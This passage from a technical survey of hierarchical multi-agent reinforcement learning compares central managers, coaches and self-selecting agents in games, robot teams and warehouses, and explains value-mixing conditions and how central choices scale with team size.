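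ALMA did best on tasks that Iqbal and colleagues designed or adapted for it, and COPA clearly beat ALMA on the task that Liu and colleagues designed for COPA. Subtask rewards seem to help when the work divides into separate jobs, such as putting out fires in different buildings. Otherwise, a shared reward seems to work better.

CORD's results again show that a controller with a shared reward can depend heavily on extra training terms. Without the two bonuses, CORD's score with unfamiliar teammates fell from 139 to 93 in the five-agent task, well below COPA's. With a full team of its own agents, the score fell only from 183 to 176.

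### Changing only the reward

HiMPo's test of reward hiding changed only the workers' rewards, and the team in that test did not share a reward. Marzi and colleagues also tested hiding the task reward from sub-managers, a middle level in a task where robots explore an area. Each sub-manager normally learns from the top manager's advantage plus the task reward of the worker that received its goal. Without the workers' reward, the return with seven robots fell from 121 to 67. The top manager's advantage is the same for every goal a sub-manager sends in a given interval, so the sub-manager cannot learn from it which of those goals was good. Hiding the task reward can therefore harm a level that has to learn from several choices at once.

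Yang and colleagues made a similar comparison with a shared reward, in a simulated three-against-three ball game. Agents trained on a mixture of team reward and decoder bonus performed about as well as flat methods. Agents that received only the bonus did worst, because their skills were recognisable but not necessarily useful. Agents with hand-written rewards for two skills, scoring and stealing the ball, did best. Goal-specific rewards can therefore beat a team reward combined with a bonus that ties behaviour to the goal, at least when the designer knows which goals matter. However, the agents chose their own skills, and the hand-written version also used a different set of skills.

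A decisive experiment would combine these two approaches, with a central controller and a shared team task. Cooperative Coordination would be a good starting point, because only the controller sees which landmarks are targets. Only the workers' reward would vary between versions. Every version would use the same landmarks as goals, the same observations, the same worker network and the same number of steps per goal, and the controller would always learn from the team's reward.

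| Version | Worker's reward |
|---|---|
| Feudal | Minus the distance to the named landmark |
| Coach | The team's reward |
| Coach with a tie to behaviour | The team's reward, plus a bonus if a decoder can tell from the worker's movements which landmark the controller named |
| Mixed | Part goal reward and part team reward |

Every version would have to give collision penalties to the same agents, unlike in Ahilan and Dayan's comparison. Each version should also run with and without pretraining, because practising under a manager that guesses suits a feudal reward better than a team reward. Besides the team's score, the experimenters should measure how often the controller names a useful landmark and how often the workers go there, to show whether a poor score comes from bad instructions or from workers that ignore good ones.

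A second test would replace the trained controller with one that names a wrong landmark at a fixed rate, such as 0%, 10% or 30%, and let workers see the colours of nearby landmarks. The feudal workers should follow wrong instructions even when they can see the mistake, while the coached players should learn to correct some of the errors. Raising the error rate would show how accurate a manager must be before obedience works better than the workers' own judgement.

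## Agents that choose their own goals

Feudal managers and coaches both need a communication channel to every agent while the system runs. If each agent picks its own goal, the team doesn't need that channel, but three robots may again head for the same target. Training then has to provide the coordination that the controller provided. Tang and colleagues tested how well training can do this. They took a two-level agent, trained its goal selection in three ways, and compared the results in a defensive drill from Fever Basketball, a commercial mobile game.

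### Three defenders and six goals

Three agents defend against three attackers, which follow a built-in policy that plays much better than the average person. A round lasts up to 20 seconds. At the end, the team receives −1 if the attackers score and +1 if they don't, with no other rewards.

Each defender chooses one of six goals, which are to run to or closely mark any one of the three attackers. A goal lasts up to 15 steps but ends early if the attackers pass the ball, so all three defenders choose again at the same time. The low-level policy receives a reward of 2 for standing in a narrow zone in front of its attacker, −0.01 for standing anywhere else, and a bonus of 2 for blocking a shot while marking closely. As in FMH, the low-level policy trains first, here for 200,000 updates with random goals.

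The high-level policy observes the positions of the ball and all six players, so every defender has information about the state of play but not about what its teammates are about to choose. Any benefit from central control therefore has to come from better coordination or better learning.

In the first version, h-IL, each defender learns a value Qᵢ for each of its six goals from its own records and treats its teammates as part of the environment. When the attackers miss, every defender gets the same +1, even if it left its attacker unguarded.

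The second version, h-Comm, adds an exchange in the middle of the choice. A neural network computes several layers of intermediate numbers, its hidden states, on the way from observations to goal values. In h-Comm, each defender also receives the average of its teammates' hidden states:

cᵢ = (1 / (N − 1)) × Σ hₖ, summed over all teammates k ≠ i

With h-Comm, a defender can consider which goals its teammates favour before choosing its own. This requires a central exchange of information at every goal choice, both during and after training, but no central controller assigns the goals. Because h-Comm averages the information it shares, a defender with two teammates cannot tell which of them favours which attacker.

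In the third version, h-Qmix, the defenders exchange no information at run time. During training, a mixing network combines the three defenders' goal values into one team value, which is trained on the team's reward. After training, each defender picks the goal with the highest value on its own list, without the mixing network.

### Why separate choices can add up to the best joint choice

Picking separately is safe only if the best joint choice consists of each agent's own best choice. h-Qmix guarantees this with a condition on the mixing network:

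Q_tot = M(Q₁, …, Q_N), with ∂Q_tot/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i

In words, raising one agent's value can never lower the team's. Suppose defender 1 values marking the centre at 0.6 and marking the forward at 0.2, while defender 2 values them at 0.1 and 0.5. If the mixer computes 2Q₁ + Q₂, the four combinations are worth:

| | Defender 2 marks the centre | Defender 2 marks the forward |
|---|---|---|
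| Defender 1 marks the centre | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Defender 1 marks the forward | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The value is highest, at 1.7, when each defender takes its own favourite goal. This holds for any non-negative weights, because moving an agent away from its favourite cannot raise its own term. With three defenders and six goals, comparing six values per defender finds the best of the 216 combinations.

In h-Qmix, the mixer is a small neural network instead of a weighted sum. Other networks set its weights from the full state, so one defender's choice can count for more in some situations than in others. Taking the absolute value of each weight keeps it from going negative.

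### A game the mixing condition cannot represent

Some team rewards break the condition. One example adapts a small game that Son, Kim and colleagues used in 2019 to introduce QTRAN, a rival method. Two robots stand near a heavy crate, and each picks one of three goals for the next cycle: lift the crate, patrol or recharge. If both lift, the team earns 8. If only one lifts, the crate falls and the team loses 12. If neither lifts, the team earns 0.

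| | Robot 2 lifts | Robot 2 patrols | Robot 2 recharges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 lifts | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| Robot 1 patrols | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| Robot 1 recharges | −12 | 0 | 0 |

If robot 1 values lifting at least as highly as patrolling, the condition requires the team's value for (lift, patrol) to be at least its value for (patrol, patrol), but the true rewards are −12 and 0. If robot 1 values patrolling at least as highly as lifting, the condition requires (patrol, lift) to be worth at least as much as (lift, lift), but the true rewards are −12 and 8. Neither ranking fits the rewards, because whether lifting is good for robot 1 depends on what robot 2 does at the same time.

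The mixer can only reach an approximation, and which one it reaches depends on how often the robots try each goal. If they try all nine combinations equally often, two approximations have similar errors. One ranks lifting first for both robots, giving 8 to joint lifting and −6 to everything else, with a total squared error of 288. The other ranks lifting last, giving −8 to every combination that includes lifting, including joint lifting, and 0 to the rest, with an error of 320.

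When each robot lifts on a third of its tries, the first approximation, which leads to the right choice, fits slightly better. At 30% the wrong ranking fits better, and at 10% it has less than a fifth of the right one's error. Learning tends to make lifting rarer, because with a teammate that picks at random, lifting averages −5.3 and patrolling −4. The rarer lifting becomes, the better the wrong ranking fits the data. If the robots follow that ranking, the team earns 0 instead of 8.

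Two robots that always lift earn the full 8, so they don't need a controller to play this game well. Any individual values that rank lifting first would lead them to do this. The property they need is called Individual-Global-Max, which means that the agents' individual favourites together form the best joint choice. Monotonic mixing is sufficient but not necessary for it. The robots fail because they don't learn suitable values, as in the climbing game, where penalties for mismatched actions also steer agents away from the best plan.

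Independent learners can find the better plan when the penalty for mismatched choices is small. In one of Tang and colleagues' trash-collection tasks, two agents earn 1 if both use the upper bin, 0.5 if both use the lower one and 0.1 if they use different bins. With a teammate that picks at random, the upper bin earns 0.55 on average and the lower one 0.30, so each agent's own estimates favour the upper bin. On this task, h-IL came close to the optimum without mixing or communication.

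### What a better replay buffer did for independent defenders

Tang and colleagues scored the basketball defenders on how often they blocked a shot and how often the attackers missed. The table shows averages over five training runs. ACER is their improved way of replaying past experience.

| Method | Blocked shots | Missed shots |
|---|---|---|
| Flat independent learners | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Trained low level, random goals | 0.16 | 0.43 |
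| h-IL | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| h-Qmix | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| h-Comm | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| h-IL with ACER | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| h-Comm with ACER | 0.37 | 0.58 |

Trained low-level skills lowered the miss rate the most, by 18 points, even when the defenders picked goals at random. Learning to choose goals independently lowered it by another 7 points, and adding either the mixer or the exchange of hidden states lowered it by 5 more. Flat versions of QMIX and of the communication network did no better than flat independent learners.

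h-Comm and h-Qmix reach the same miss rate by different tactics. The h-Comm defenders shift quickly and double up on an attacker, which produces more blocks but sometimes leaves another attacker free. The h-Qmix defenders mostly mark one attacker each. A one-to-one assignment, the kind of plan a dispatcher would issue, can therefore emerge from central training alone.

The 5-point gap between h-IL and the other two is modest. If each rate comes from the last 100 rounds of five runs, a 5-point gap in the miss rate is about 1.6 standard errors, so chance could explain it. The 7-point gap in blocks between h-IL and h-Comm is less likely to be due to chance.

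ACER (Augmented Concurrent Experience Replay) makes two changes to training. The first creates more data for the goal level. A goal that runs for 15 steps normally yields one record, which contains the starting state, the goal, the reward collected and the final state. Because the defender pursues the same goal throughout, ACER can also start a shorter record at each later step, which gives 15 records instead of one.

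The second change is that ACER replays the same moments for all the defenders, so they learn from the same situations. With ordinary replay, one defender may be learning from an early round while another is learning from a late one, when the team played differently.

With ACER, h-IL matches the miss rate of plain h-Comm and slightly exceeds its block rate, even though its defenders exchange no information at run time. Much of the original gap therefore came from unstable learning with too little data rather than from the lack of a central exchange. h-Comm gained less from ACER. Tang and colleagues suggest this may be because communication and central learning had already made its training more stable.

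The fairest comparison gives ACER to both methods. The gap in blocks then shrinks from 7 points to 1, but the gap in misses shrinks only from 5 to 3, so the exchange may still help. Tang and colleagues never tested the two changes separately, so it is unclear whether the improvement came from having more records or from aligning them. Aligning them also requires storing the defenders' records together, so h-IL with ACER no longer trains the defenders fully independently.

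This result also depends on the defenders seeing the whole court. In Ahilan and Dayan's Cooperative Communication task, a listener could not learn its target's colour from any replay buffer.

### HSD: learned skills and unfamiliar teammates

Tang and colleagues wrote the six goals by hand. HSD, the skill-discovery method of Yang and colleagues (2019), keeps the same division between training and execution but lets the goals emerge during training. Its low-level reward is the mixture of team reward and decoder bonus described in the comparison of feudal managers and coaches. As in h-Qmix, the high level uses a mixing network to train the joint value of the agents' skills on the team's reward, and each agent then picks its skill from its own observations. The low level uses independent Q-learning, on the grounds that players in a sport can master their skills outside team practice.

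In the three-against-three ball game, each agent chooses one of four skills and keeps it for 10 steps. The skills start as arbitrary labels. In one trained team, skill 2 came to mean defending and stealing the ball, and agents used it mostly when the other side had possession. Skill 0 meant moving up the field, and skills 1 and 3 meant waiting near the opponents' goal to shoot. Agents often chose complementary skills, such as one staying back while two attacked. Agents that held a skill for 10 or 20 steps did better than agents that held it for 5.

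Yang and colleagues also tested each team after replacing one or two of its agents with scripted players it had never trained with. The table gives the percentage of games won and lost, and the remaining games were draws.

| Teammates | HSD | Flat QMIX | Flat independent learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those from training | 46 won, 39 lost | 55 won, 23 lost | 36 won, 46 lost |
| One scripted | 49 won, 45 lost | 48 won, 44 lost | 32 won, 54 lost |
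| Two scripted | 52 won, 45 lost | 45 won, 51 lost | 37 won, 58 lost |

Flat QMIX was clearly the best when it played with its own teammates. It lost that lead with one scripted teammate and fell behind with two, while HSD won slightly more often than it lost in every case. Yang and colleagues attribute this to HSD's independently trained low level, since QMIX's agents learned all their behaviour around one another. Training agents together can thus help their separate choices fit well, but those choices may be suited to particular teammates.

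The same experiment shows roughly how much the choice of skill mattered. When one of the three agents had to play the defensive skill all game, HSD won 43% of games and lost 42%. With a fixed offensive skill, it won 45% and lost 41%. Both results are within the margin of error of those for the team whose agents all chose their own skills. Fixing one agent's skill made little difference in this game, so the game is a weak test of methods for choosing skills.

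### HAVEN: mixing at both levels

Xu, Bai and colleagues argued in *HAVEN* (2023) that independent learning at the low level brings back the credit-assignment problem, because agents that coordinate their choice of skills still share a single reward for their movements. HAVEN therefore uses a QMIX-style mixer at each level, but only during training. Every three steps, each agent uses its own observations and its previous goal to pick one of eight goals, which have no preset meaning. A second network then picks the agent's actions, given the goal.

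A third set of networks estimates V, the team's expected future reward. V is used to compute the high level's advantage, which links the levels and is divided equally over the steps of the cycle, as in HiMPo. Suppose V is 5 at the start of a three-step cycle, the team's only reward is 1, on the last step, and V is 4.6 afterwards. Ignoring the discount, the advantage is 1 + 4.6 − 5 = 0.6, or 0.2 per step.

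HAVEN adds the team's reward at each step to the equal shares, so the low level receives 0.2, 0.2 and 1.2 over the three steps. The shares credit every step because the cycle went better than expected, and the team's reward gives extra credit to the step that earned the point.

In HAVEN's ablation on two StarCraft maps, both the advantage and the team's reward mattered. On MMM2, a hard map with mixed units, agents that learned from the advantage alone did far worse than the full system. On 2c_vs_64zg, agents that learned from the team's reward alone did not do well. The MMM2 result seems to contradict HiMPo's grid world, where workers that also received their own task reward earned about a third as much on the hard version as those that did not. But in HiMPo's task each worker's individual reward could conflict with the team's interest, while HAVEN's agents share one reward.

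Xu and colleagues report learning curves for nine StarCraft maps instead of final win rates. HAVEN did much better than plain QMIX, most clearly on three hard maps (2c_vs_64zg, MMM2 and 27m_vs_30m). HSD did poorly, possibly because it had been tested only in a fully visible game. In four football drills, adding HAVEN improved both VDN and QMIX.

HAVEN performed worse when goals lasted four or five steps instead of three, especially on MMM2. This fits its theory, which shows that improving each level improves the team's behaviour if the other level stays fixed, the discount factors are close to 1 and the cycles are short. In practice, both levels learn at once, so the first condition doesn't hold. Three steps is also very short for a goal, since FMH held goals for eight steps and HSD for ten. HAVEN's advantage may come more from its additional networks and training signals than from long-range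 planning. Comparing HAVEN with a plain QMIX of the same size would help to separate these explanations.

### Robots with a fixed or constrained low level

In 2025 and 2026, several groups trained simulated robots and vehicles centrally but let each one choose its own goals. They replaced much of the learned low-level control with methods from control engineering, which compute movements from a model of the robot and enforce safe distances. The learned part mainly decides where to go or what manoeuvre to make.

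Studt and Schildbach (2025), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Low-Level MPC for Multi-Agent Control*, used two predators that hunt three faster prey. Each predator picks one prey and a point within 10 metres of it. A planner then computes accelerations for the next five steps that move the predator towards the point while keeping it away from obstacles and its partner. The predator carries out only the first acceleration before choosing a prey and point again, so it selects goals as often as it selects accelerations.

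In the hardest layout, a collision ended the episode. The predators caught all the prey in 99.4% of 1,000 test episodes, taking about 75 steps on average. A flat policy succeeded in 0.8%. A flat policy with a similar planner correcting its unsafe actions succeeded in 96.6% but took about 145 steps. The safety layer accounts for most of the success, and the choice of target points accounts for most of the speed. Each predator also observes the last target its partner chose, so it gets some of the information that h-Comm's exchange provides, but one step late. The experiments used only teams of two.

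Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues (2025) worked with much larger groups in *HMARL-CBF*. Simulated cars pass through merging lanes, intersections and other bottlenecks, each heading for its own destination. Every car uses its own sensors to choose from five skills (cruise, speed up, slow down, change lane left or change lane right). At each step, solving a small optimisation problem gives a steering and acceleration command that satisfies the safety constraints. These constraints, called control barrier functions, limit how quickly a car may approach the edge of the safe region, so that the car never crosses it. The low-level reward includes a share of the high level's advantage, as in HAVEN.

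Ahmad and colleagues also tested cars that picked skills at random, and team sizes that they had not used in training. A car succeeds if it reaches its destination without crashing or leaving the road.

| Road | Cars in training | Random skills | Learned choice | Learned choice, more cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 15 | 94% | 99% | 98% (20 cars) |
| Intersection | 30 | 86% | 97% | 94% (40 cars) |
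| Roundabout | 30 | 68% | 99% | 98% (40 cars) |
| Bottleneck | 25 | 65% | 99% | 98% (30 cars) |
| Tollgate | 40 | 91% | 99% | 99% (45 cars) |

As with the basketball defenders, random goals with a competent low level were enough for much of the success, and on some roads nearly all of it. The flat policies succeeded 0% of the time. Choosing goals well helped most at the roundabout and the bottleneck, where it raised success by more than 30 points. Adding up to a third more cars lowered success by at most 3 points, although the cars share one network and had never trained in that much traffic. Skills also carried over between roads. Cars with skills from the intersection and a newly trained high level succeeded 96% of the time at the roundabout.

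*Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) allows a larger change in team size. In its system, HMM, each robot picks a nearby point to move to every eight steps, based on its own state and the states of neighbours and obstacles within its sensing range. A graph neural network summarises these states, however many there are, so the same policy can run in a team of any size. The robots train with a central value function, and afterwards each chooses its points independently.

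A fixed controller steers the robot towards the chosen point and removes any part of the movement that would bring it too close to something. The minimum distance grows with speed to leave room for braking. A robot approaching at speed v that can decelerate at rate a needs an extra distance of v²/(2a), so doubling the speed quadruples the braking distance.

Because the controller does not learn, a given set of points always has the same effect on the team. This removes the non-stationarity between levels, which pretraining in FMH only reduces. Guo and colleagues conclude that the high-level problem is stationary, but this is true only for the team as a whole. For each robot, the problem still changes as its teammates learn and make different choices.

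To measure how much goal selection contributed, they removed it and let the safe controller drive each robot straight to its final goal. The table shows the share of robots that reached their goals safely.

| Task | No learned choice | Learned choice |
|---|---|---|
| Cover a set of goals, any robot to any goal | 49.2% | 87.3% |
| Form an evenly spaced line | 48.2% | 85.8% |
| Reach a fixed goal each | 71.0% | 71.9% |
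| Reach a fixed goal each, with car-like steering | 54.7% | 64.7% |
| Drones, simple dynamics | 42.9% | 93.7% |
| Drones, realistic dynamics | 94.9% | 99.2% |

In the four ground tasks, learned goal choices help far more when the robots have to divide the work than when each starts with its own goal. With fixed goals and simple dynamics, the benefit is 1 point. In the drone tasks, learned waypoints can also help by steering robots around obstacles where a straight route would leave them stuck.

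Guo and colleagues trained policies with three robots and then tested them with up to 21 robots, or up to 21 obstacles, on a map of the same size. Robots stayed safe nearly 100% of the time, while the learned baselines broke down as the map filled up, and HMM had the highest success rate in most environments. The safety result is weak evidence about goal selection, since the fixed controller enforces the distances whatever point the robot picks. The success rates are better evidence that goal selection learned with three robots transfers to more crowded maps. But HMM's baselines have no goal level, so the experiment does not test whether a central planner with the same safe controller would have done better at 21 robots, where assigning goals centrally is also much harder.

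## How a central choice grows with the team

A robot that picks its own waypoint considers only its own options, however many teammates it has. A controller that picks for everyone has to consider combinations. If each of n agents can receive any of K goals, the number of joint choices is

K × K × … × K = Kⁿ

Three robots choosing among three targets have 27 joint choices, and ten robots choosing among ten targets have ten billion. A warehouse with 24 workers and 22 zones has 22²⁴, or about 10³², ways to assign each worker to a zone. The number also grows quickly if an agent can hold several goals at once. If each of four cameras can follow any subset of five targets, each camera has 2⁵ = 32 options, and the team has 2²⁰, or about a million, possible assignments.

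The number of possible schedules grows in a similar way when each worker gets an ordered list of tasks. Carvalho and Sengupta (2022), in *Hierarchically Structured Scheduling and Execution of Tasks in a Multi-Agent Environment*, count m! / (m − nk)! ways to give each of n workers k of the m waiting tasks. Three workers who each take three of ten tasks therefore have 3,628,800 possible schedules. Even if no two workers can have the same target, there are about 6 × 10²³ ways to assign 24 targets to 24 workers.

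A controller that learns a value for each joint choice must find the highest value every time it picks goals and at each training update. It must also learn those values from experience, and even a million training choices would sample a negligible fraction of 10³² possible joint choices. Practical controllers therefore break the joint choice into parts.

| How the controller chooses | Work for 24 workers and 22 zones | What it gives up |
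|---|---|---|
| Scores every joint choice | About 10³² scores | Nothing, but no computer can do it |
| Has one set of outputs per worker | 528 scores, all at once | One worker's choice cannot depend on another's |
| Chooses for one worker after another | 24 rounds of 22 scores | Speed, and the chance to revise earlier choices |
| Samples some joint choices and keeps the best | One score per sample | Any guarantee of finding the best choice |
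| Scores each worker–zone pair and runs a solver | 528 scores and one solver run | Effects that a sum of pair scores cannot express |

Coarser goals also reduce the number of combinations. In the air-ground delivery system described earlier, the manager picks only a vehicle type for each order and leaves the specific vehicle to the lower level. With 20 orders and 50 vehicles, the manager would face about a million combinations instead of 10³⁴, but it would not control which vehicle takes which order.

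### One set of outputs per worker

The simplest controller reads the whole situation once and has a separate set of K outputs for each agent. The probability of a joint choice is then a product:

P(g₁, …, gₙ | s) = P₁(g₁ | s) × … × Pₙ(gₙ | s)

Here s is the situation and gᵢ is agent i's goal. This form can represent any single plan for each situation, including the best one, but it cannot mix two plans. If the controller splits its probability between two equally good plans, its robots can collide just as they would if each picked a plan at random on its own, so training has to settle on one plan.

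*Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Logistics with Robotic and Human Co-Workers* (Krnjaic, Steleac and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) used a manager of this kind in simulated warehouses based on customers of the logistics company Dematic. In four of the warehouses, human pickers load items onto automated vehicles, which carry whole orders to a delivery point. In the other two, picking robots load storage containers onto vehicles, which take them to people at fixed stations. A picker and a vehicle must meet at the right shelf each time, so the workers depend on one another.

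The manager assigns a zone to each free worker. The worker picks a location within that zone, and a standard path-finding program drives it there. Unlike in FMH, the goal does not change the worker's reward. At the first four sites, pickers earn 0.1 for each item they load, vehicles earn 0.1 for each item they receive and each order they deliver, and both lose 0.01 per step. The manager's reward is the sum of the workers' rewards while they carry out the goals it has just set. The manager and workers train together from the start.

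| Site | Item locations | Zones | Workers | Joint zone choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 200 | 4 | 12 | 2 × 10⁷ |
| Medium | 400 | 10 | 18 | 10¹⁸ |
| Large | 1,276 | 22 | 24 | 2 × 10³² |
| Disjoint (two halls and a passage) | 1,392 | 24 | 20 | 4 × 10²⁷ |
| Small, containers | 160 | 10 | 12 | 10¹² |
| Large, containers | 448 | 28 | 21 | 2 × 10³⁰ |

In the baselines without a manager, each worker chooses for itself among all the item locations, and the same path-finding program drives it there, so the comparison comes close to a test of a manager against self-selection. Krnjaic and colleagues ran it with three learning methods, in which workers either had independent networks, shared one network with all workers of their type, or kept separate networks but learned from one another's experience.

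The table shows order lines picked per hour, averaged over the last 50 of 10,000 training episodes. An order line is one item and the quantity required.

| Method | Small | Medium | Large | Disjoint | Small, containers | Large, containers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best hand-written rule | 901.3 | 1,098.1 | 1,230.2 | 677.4 | 52.7 | 67.1 |
| Independent networks | 1,053.0 | 1,206.4 | 1,263.9 | 733.2 | 65.2 | 80.4 |
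| Independent networks, manager | 1,025.9 | 1,232.1 | 1,354.2 | 794.1 | 66.7 | 86.0 |
| Shared network | 990.9 | 1,142.7 | 1,235.0 | 688.7 | 60.8 | 72.1 |
| Shared network, manager | 1,030.8 | 1,232.8 | 1,363.8 | 796.9 | 66.0 | 85.0 |
| Shared experience | 1,019.7 | 1,185.1 | 1,262.9 | 739.8 | 64.8 | 82.2 |
| Shared experience, manager | 1,028.2 | 1,242.1 | 1,370.9 | 803.5 | 64.6 | 84.8 |

At the small site, independent workers without a manager did best, with 1,053.0 picks per hour against 1,030.8 for the best managed team. At the large site, the best managed team made 1,370.9 picks per hour, 8% more than the 1,263.9 made by the best team without a manager. The best managed team also led by 9% at the disjoint site, 5% at the large container site, 3% at the medium site and 2% at the small container site.

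The manager did not do worse as the number of joint choices rose. It had only 528 outputs at the large site, and it chose only for workers that were free. If two workers were free at once, there were 22² = 484 joint choices.

The manager had little private information, unlike the manager in FMH's tasks. At the first four sites, every worker observed every other worker's location and destination. Pickers also saw every order, while each vehicle saw only its own. The managed teams' lead is therefore unlikely to come mainly from what the manager knew.

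However, the manager also shortens each worker's list of options. At the large site, a worker chooses from the 58 locations in its zone instead of all 1,276. Workers that picked their own zone and then a location would get the same short lists without a manager, but Krnjaic and colleagues did not test that version. List length seems to matter because the manager's lead follows the number of item locations more closely than the number of workers. The disjoint site had one fewer worker than the large container site but three times as many locations, and the manager's lead there was almost twice as large.

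Krnjaic and colleagues had already blocked clearly useless choices, which complicates this explanation. A vehicle at the large site could go only to the locations on its order, about five of them, and a picker only to places where a vehicle was heading. Even without a manager, a worker had few valid options at any moment, although its network still needed a separate output for each of the 1,276 locations. With five items scattered over 22 zones, an item also has its zone to itself 83% of the time, so choosing a zone usually determines the item. On this view, the manager was in effect choosing the location, and part of its lead could come from central choice.

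The clearest evidence that central choice helps comes from workers that share one network. Workers with identical policies tended to collide or block one another at the container sites, and adding a manager raised the pick rate at the large site by 18%. Krnjaic and colleagues attribute this gain to the manager spreading the workers out. But separate networks without a manager also avoided much of the problem, reaching 80.4 picks per hour compared with 72.1 for the shared network.

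### One agent after another

A controller can also choose in sequence, so that each choice takes account of the earlier ones:

P(g₁, …, gₙ | s) = P(g₁ | s) × P(g₂ | s, g₁) × … × P(gₙ | s, g₁, …, gₙ₋₁)

This form can represent any mixture of plans. For example, A can go north half the time, and B can avoid going north whenever A does. However, it needs n rounds that cannot run in parallel, and a late round cannot change an early choice. Training can reduce the second problem. The greedy robot in the earlier coverage example took the east zone because it added the most coverage at that moment, but a trained controller can learn to leave the east for a teammate that can go nowhere else.

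Yang, Yang and colleagues (2023), a different group from the one behind HSD, introduced HMASD in *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Skill Discovery*. Every 10 to 50 steps, a central coordinator reads the global state and all the agents' observations. It picks a skill for the whole team, such as a tactic, and then a skill for each agent in turn, which takes n + 1 rounds for n agents. Between these choices, each agent acts on its own observations.

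As in HSD, the skills start without meaning, and the low-level reward combines the team's reward with a bonus for recognisable skills. HMASD has two such bonuses, one for the team's skill and one for each agent's own. In a small test game, two agents had to collect a red and a blue diamond, and each diamond could be collected only while the other agent stood on the button of the same colour. HMASD learned one team skill for each diamond, and four individual skills for reaching the two buttons and two diamonds.

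Yang, Yang and colleagues tested HMASD on StarCraft battles in which the team's only reward was 1 point for winning. Neither MAPPO, a widely used CTDE method, nor the Multi-Agent Transformer learned to win on any of the three maps. MASER, which gives agents subgoals from past experience, worked on only one. HMASD did much better than all three. The Multi-Agent Transformer also chooses centrally and in sequence, but it picks individual actions at every step, so sequential choice was not enough without skills.

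In the cooking game Overcooked, where each soup earns 20 points, HMASD averaged 236, 295 and 80 points on three layouts. Two methods that reward agents for exploring never averaged more than 0.13. However, HMASD learned useful behaviour in only 26 of 35 runs across all the tasks, and just 12 of the 50 individual skills it learned in StarCraft helped the team.

The HMASD paper argues that agents who pick skills from local observations, as in HSD, may duplicate one another. It doesn't test this, because none of its comparisons includes agents that choose their own skills. The closest variant assigned random skills at the start of each episode and did worse, but it also never reassigned them, so the random assignment may not be the only cause. The teams had two or three agents, with at most 27 combinations of individual skills, too few to test how the method handles larger teams.

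Chen, Lan and Aggarwal (2024), in *Variational Offline Multi-agent Skill Discovery*, tested HMASD on larger StarCraft teams of seven to ten units, again with a reward only for winning. HMASD failed on all three maps. With three skills each, ten units would have 59,049 possible skill combinations, but the failure may have more to do with how hard it is to win even once, since MAPPO and QMIX also never won. The paper's own methods did much better, but they started with skills extracted from recordings of expert play in smaller battles, while HMASD learned from scratch.

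Carvalho and Sengupta used sequential choice to fill the workers' task lists in a small grid-world warehouse. Their results suggest that the number of combinations is not always what limits a controller. The scheduler learned well with eight workers and lists of two tasks but struggled with four workers and lists of four, although it had 16 places to fill in both cases and new tasks arrived at the same rate. Carvalho and Sengupta suspect that tasks arrived too fast for four workers, and the scheduler did better when they slowed the arrivals.

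Carvalho and Sengupta also trained workers that had no schedule and shared one reward. These workers learned quickly but then improved less than the team with a scheduler. They warn against comparing the two directly, because workers without a schedule could see only a small square around themselves and had to find the tasks first.

Youssef, Noureldin and Givigi (2026) apply sequential choice to route planning in *ARMATA*. They trained a central network to divide areas among agents and order each agent's visits in a single sequence. They report solutions up to 20% better than those from three established optimisation programs, OR-Tools, CPLEX and LKH-3, in seconds instead of hours. CPLEX can find a provably optimal plan if it runs for long enough, so it presumably stopped before reaching one, or solved the division and the ordering separately. The result therefore shows how well the network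 performs under a time limit, which most dispatchers face.

### Sampling a few allocations

In ALMA, a central controller uses two networks to assign agents to subtasks. The first, the proposer, assigns agents one at a time. It represents each agent and each subtask as a vector and favours pairs whose vectors match well. After each assignment, it updates the subtask's vector so that the next choice accounts for the agents already assigned. The proposer produces 32 complete allocations, the second network estimates the value of each, and the controller uses the one with the highest estimated value.

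Training then makes the proposer more likely to produce the winning allocation, with a small bonus for keeping its proposals varied. In Iqbal and colleagues' largest tasks, five agents choose among six buildings (7,776 allocations) or eight units choose among three enemy armies (6,561). The 32 samples cover at most 0.5% of these allocations, so finding the best one depends on the proposer. If the proposer gives the best allocation a probability of 10%, the samples include it 97% of the time, but at 1% they include it only 28% of the time.

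Besides COPA and flat methods, Iqbal and colleagues compared ALMA with hand-written allocation rules. The agents following these rules learned low-level behaviour the same way ALMA's did, so only the allocation differed. In the firefighting game, the rule sent each agent to the nearest building where its abilities were most useful. Agents using this rule learned faster at first but ended up performing worse than ALMA's. In StarCraft, one rule matched unit types and another responded only to armies that were attacking. At least one of these rules sometimes came close to ALMA, but ALMA always won more.

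In the most informative test, Iqbal and colleagues took units trained under a hand-written allocation rule and let ALMA's controller allocate them without further training. The units' success rate quadrupled in a setting where the team was one unit short. Units that trained together with ALMA's controller did better still. Allocation clearly matters in these battles, but both the rule and the controller allocated units centrally, so the comparison does not show whether the units could have allocated themselves equally well.

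A fast computer could score all 7,776 allocations. The experiments therefore show that 32 samples are enough for small teams, but they give little evidence about whether 32 would be enough for a team with 10³² options.

### A separate yes or no for every pair

HiT-MAC (Xu et al., 2020), a hierarchical system for the camera-coverage task introduced earlier, breaks the choice into even smaller parts. Every 10 steps, its coordinator collects the cameras' observations and decides, for each camera-target pair, whether the camera should follow the target. With four cameras and five targets, this takes 20 yes-or-no decisions instead of one choice among 2²⁰ options. Each camera then turns left, turns right or stays still to keep its assigned targets in view, ignoring the others.

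Like COPA's coach, the coordinator uses attention to handle teams of any size. But attention compares all camera-target pairs with one another, so four cameras and five targets need 20² = 400 comparisons, while 100 cameras and 100 targets would need 10,000², or 100 million.

The controller makes 20 decisions but receives one coverage score, so it is hard to tell how much each decision contributed, which is known as the credit-assignment problem. To address this, Xu and colleagues make the critic estimate the team's future coverage as a sum of 20 terms, one for each camera–target pair, and only the sum has to match the team's reward. The network computes each term from the pair and a summary of the pairs before it, so a second camera on a target that the first already covers can count for less.

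The table shows results for four cameras and five moving targets, from three training runs with 20 test episodes. Coverage is the average share of targets in view. The last column is calculated from the reported coverage and coverage per unit of movement.

| Method | Coverage | Approximate share of steps on which a camera turns |
|---|---|---|
| HiT-MAC | 72.2% | 49% |
| Integer programming, one step at a time | 54.2% | 14% |
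| MADDPG | 45.6% | 33% |
| SQDDPG | 36.7% | 13% |
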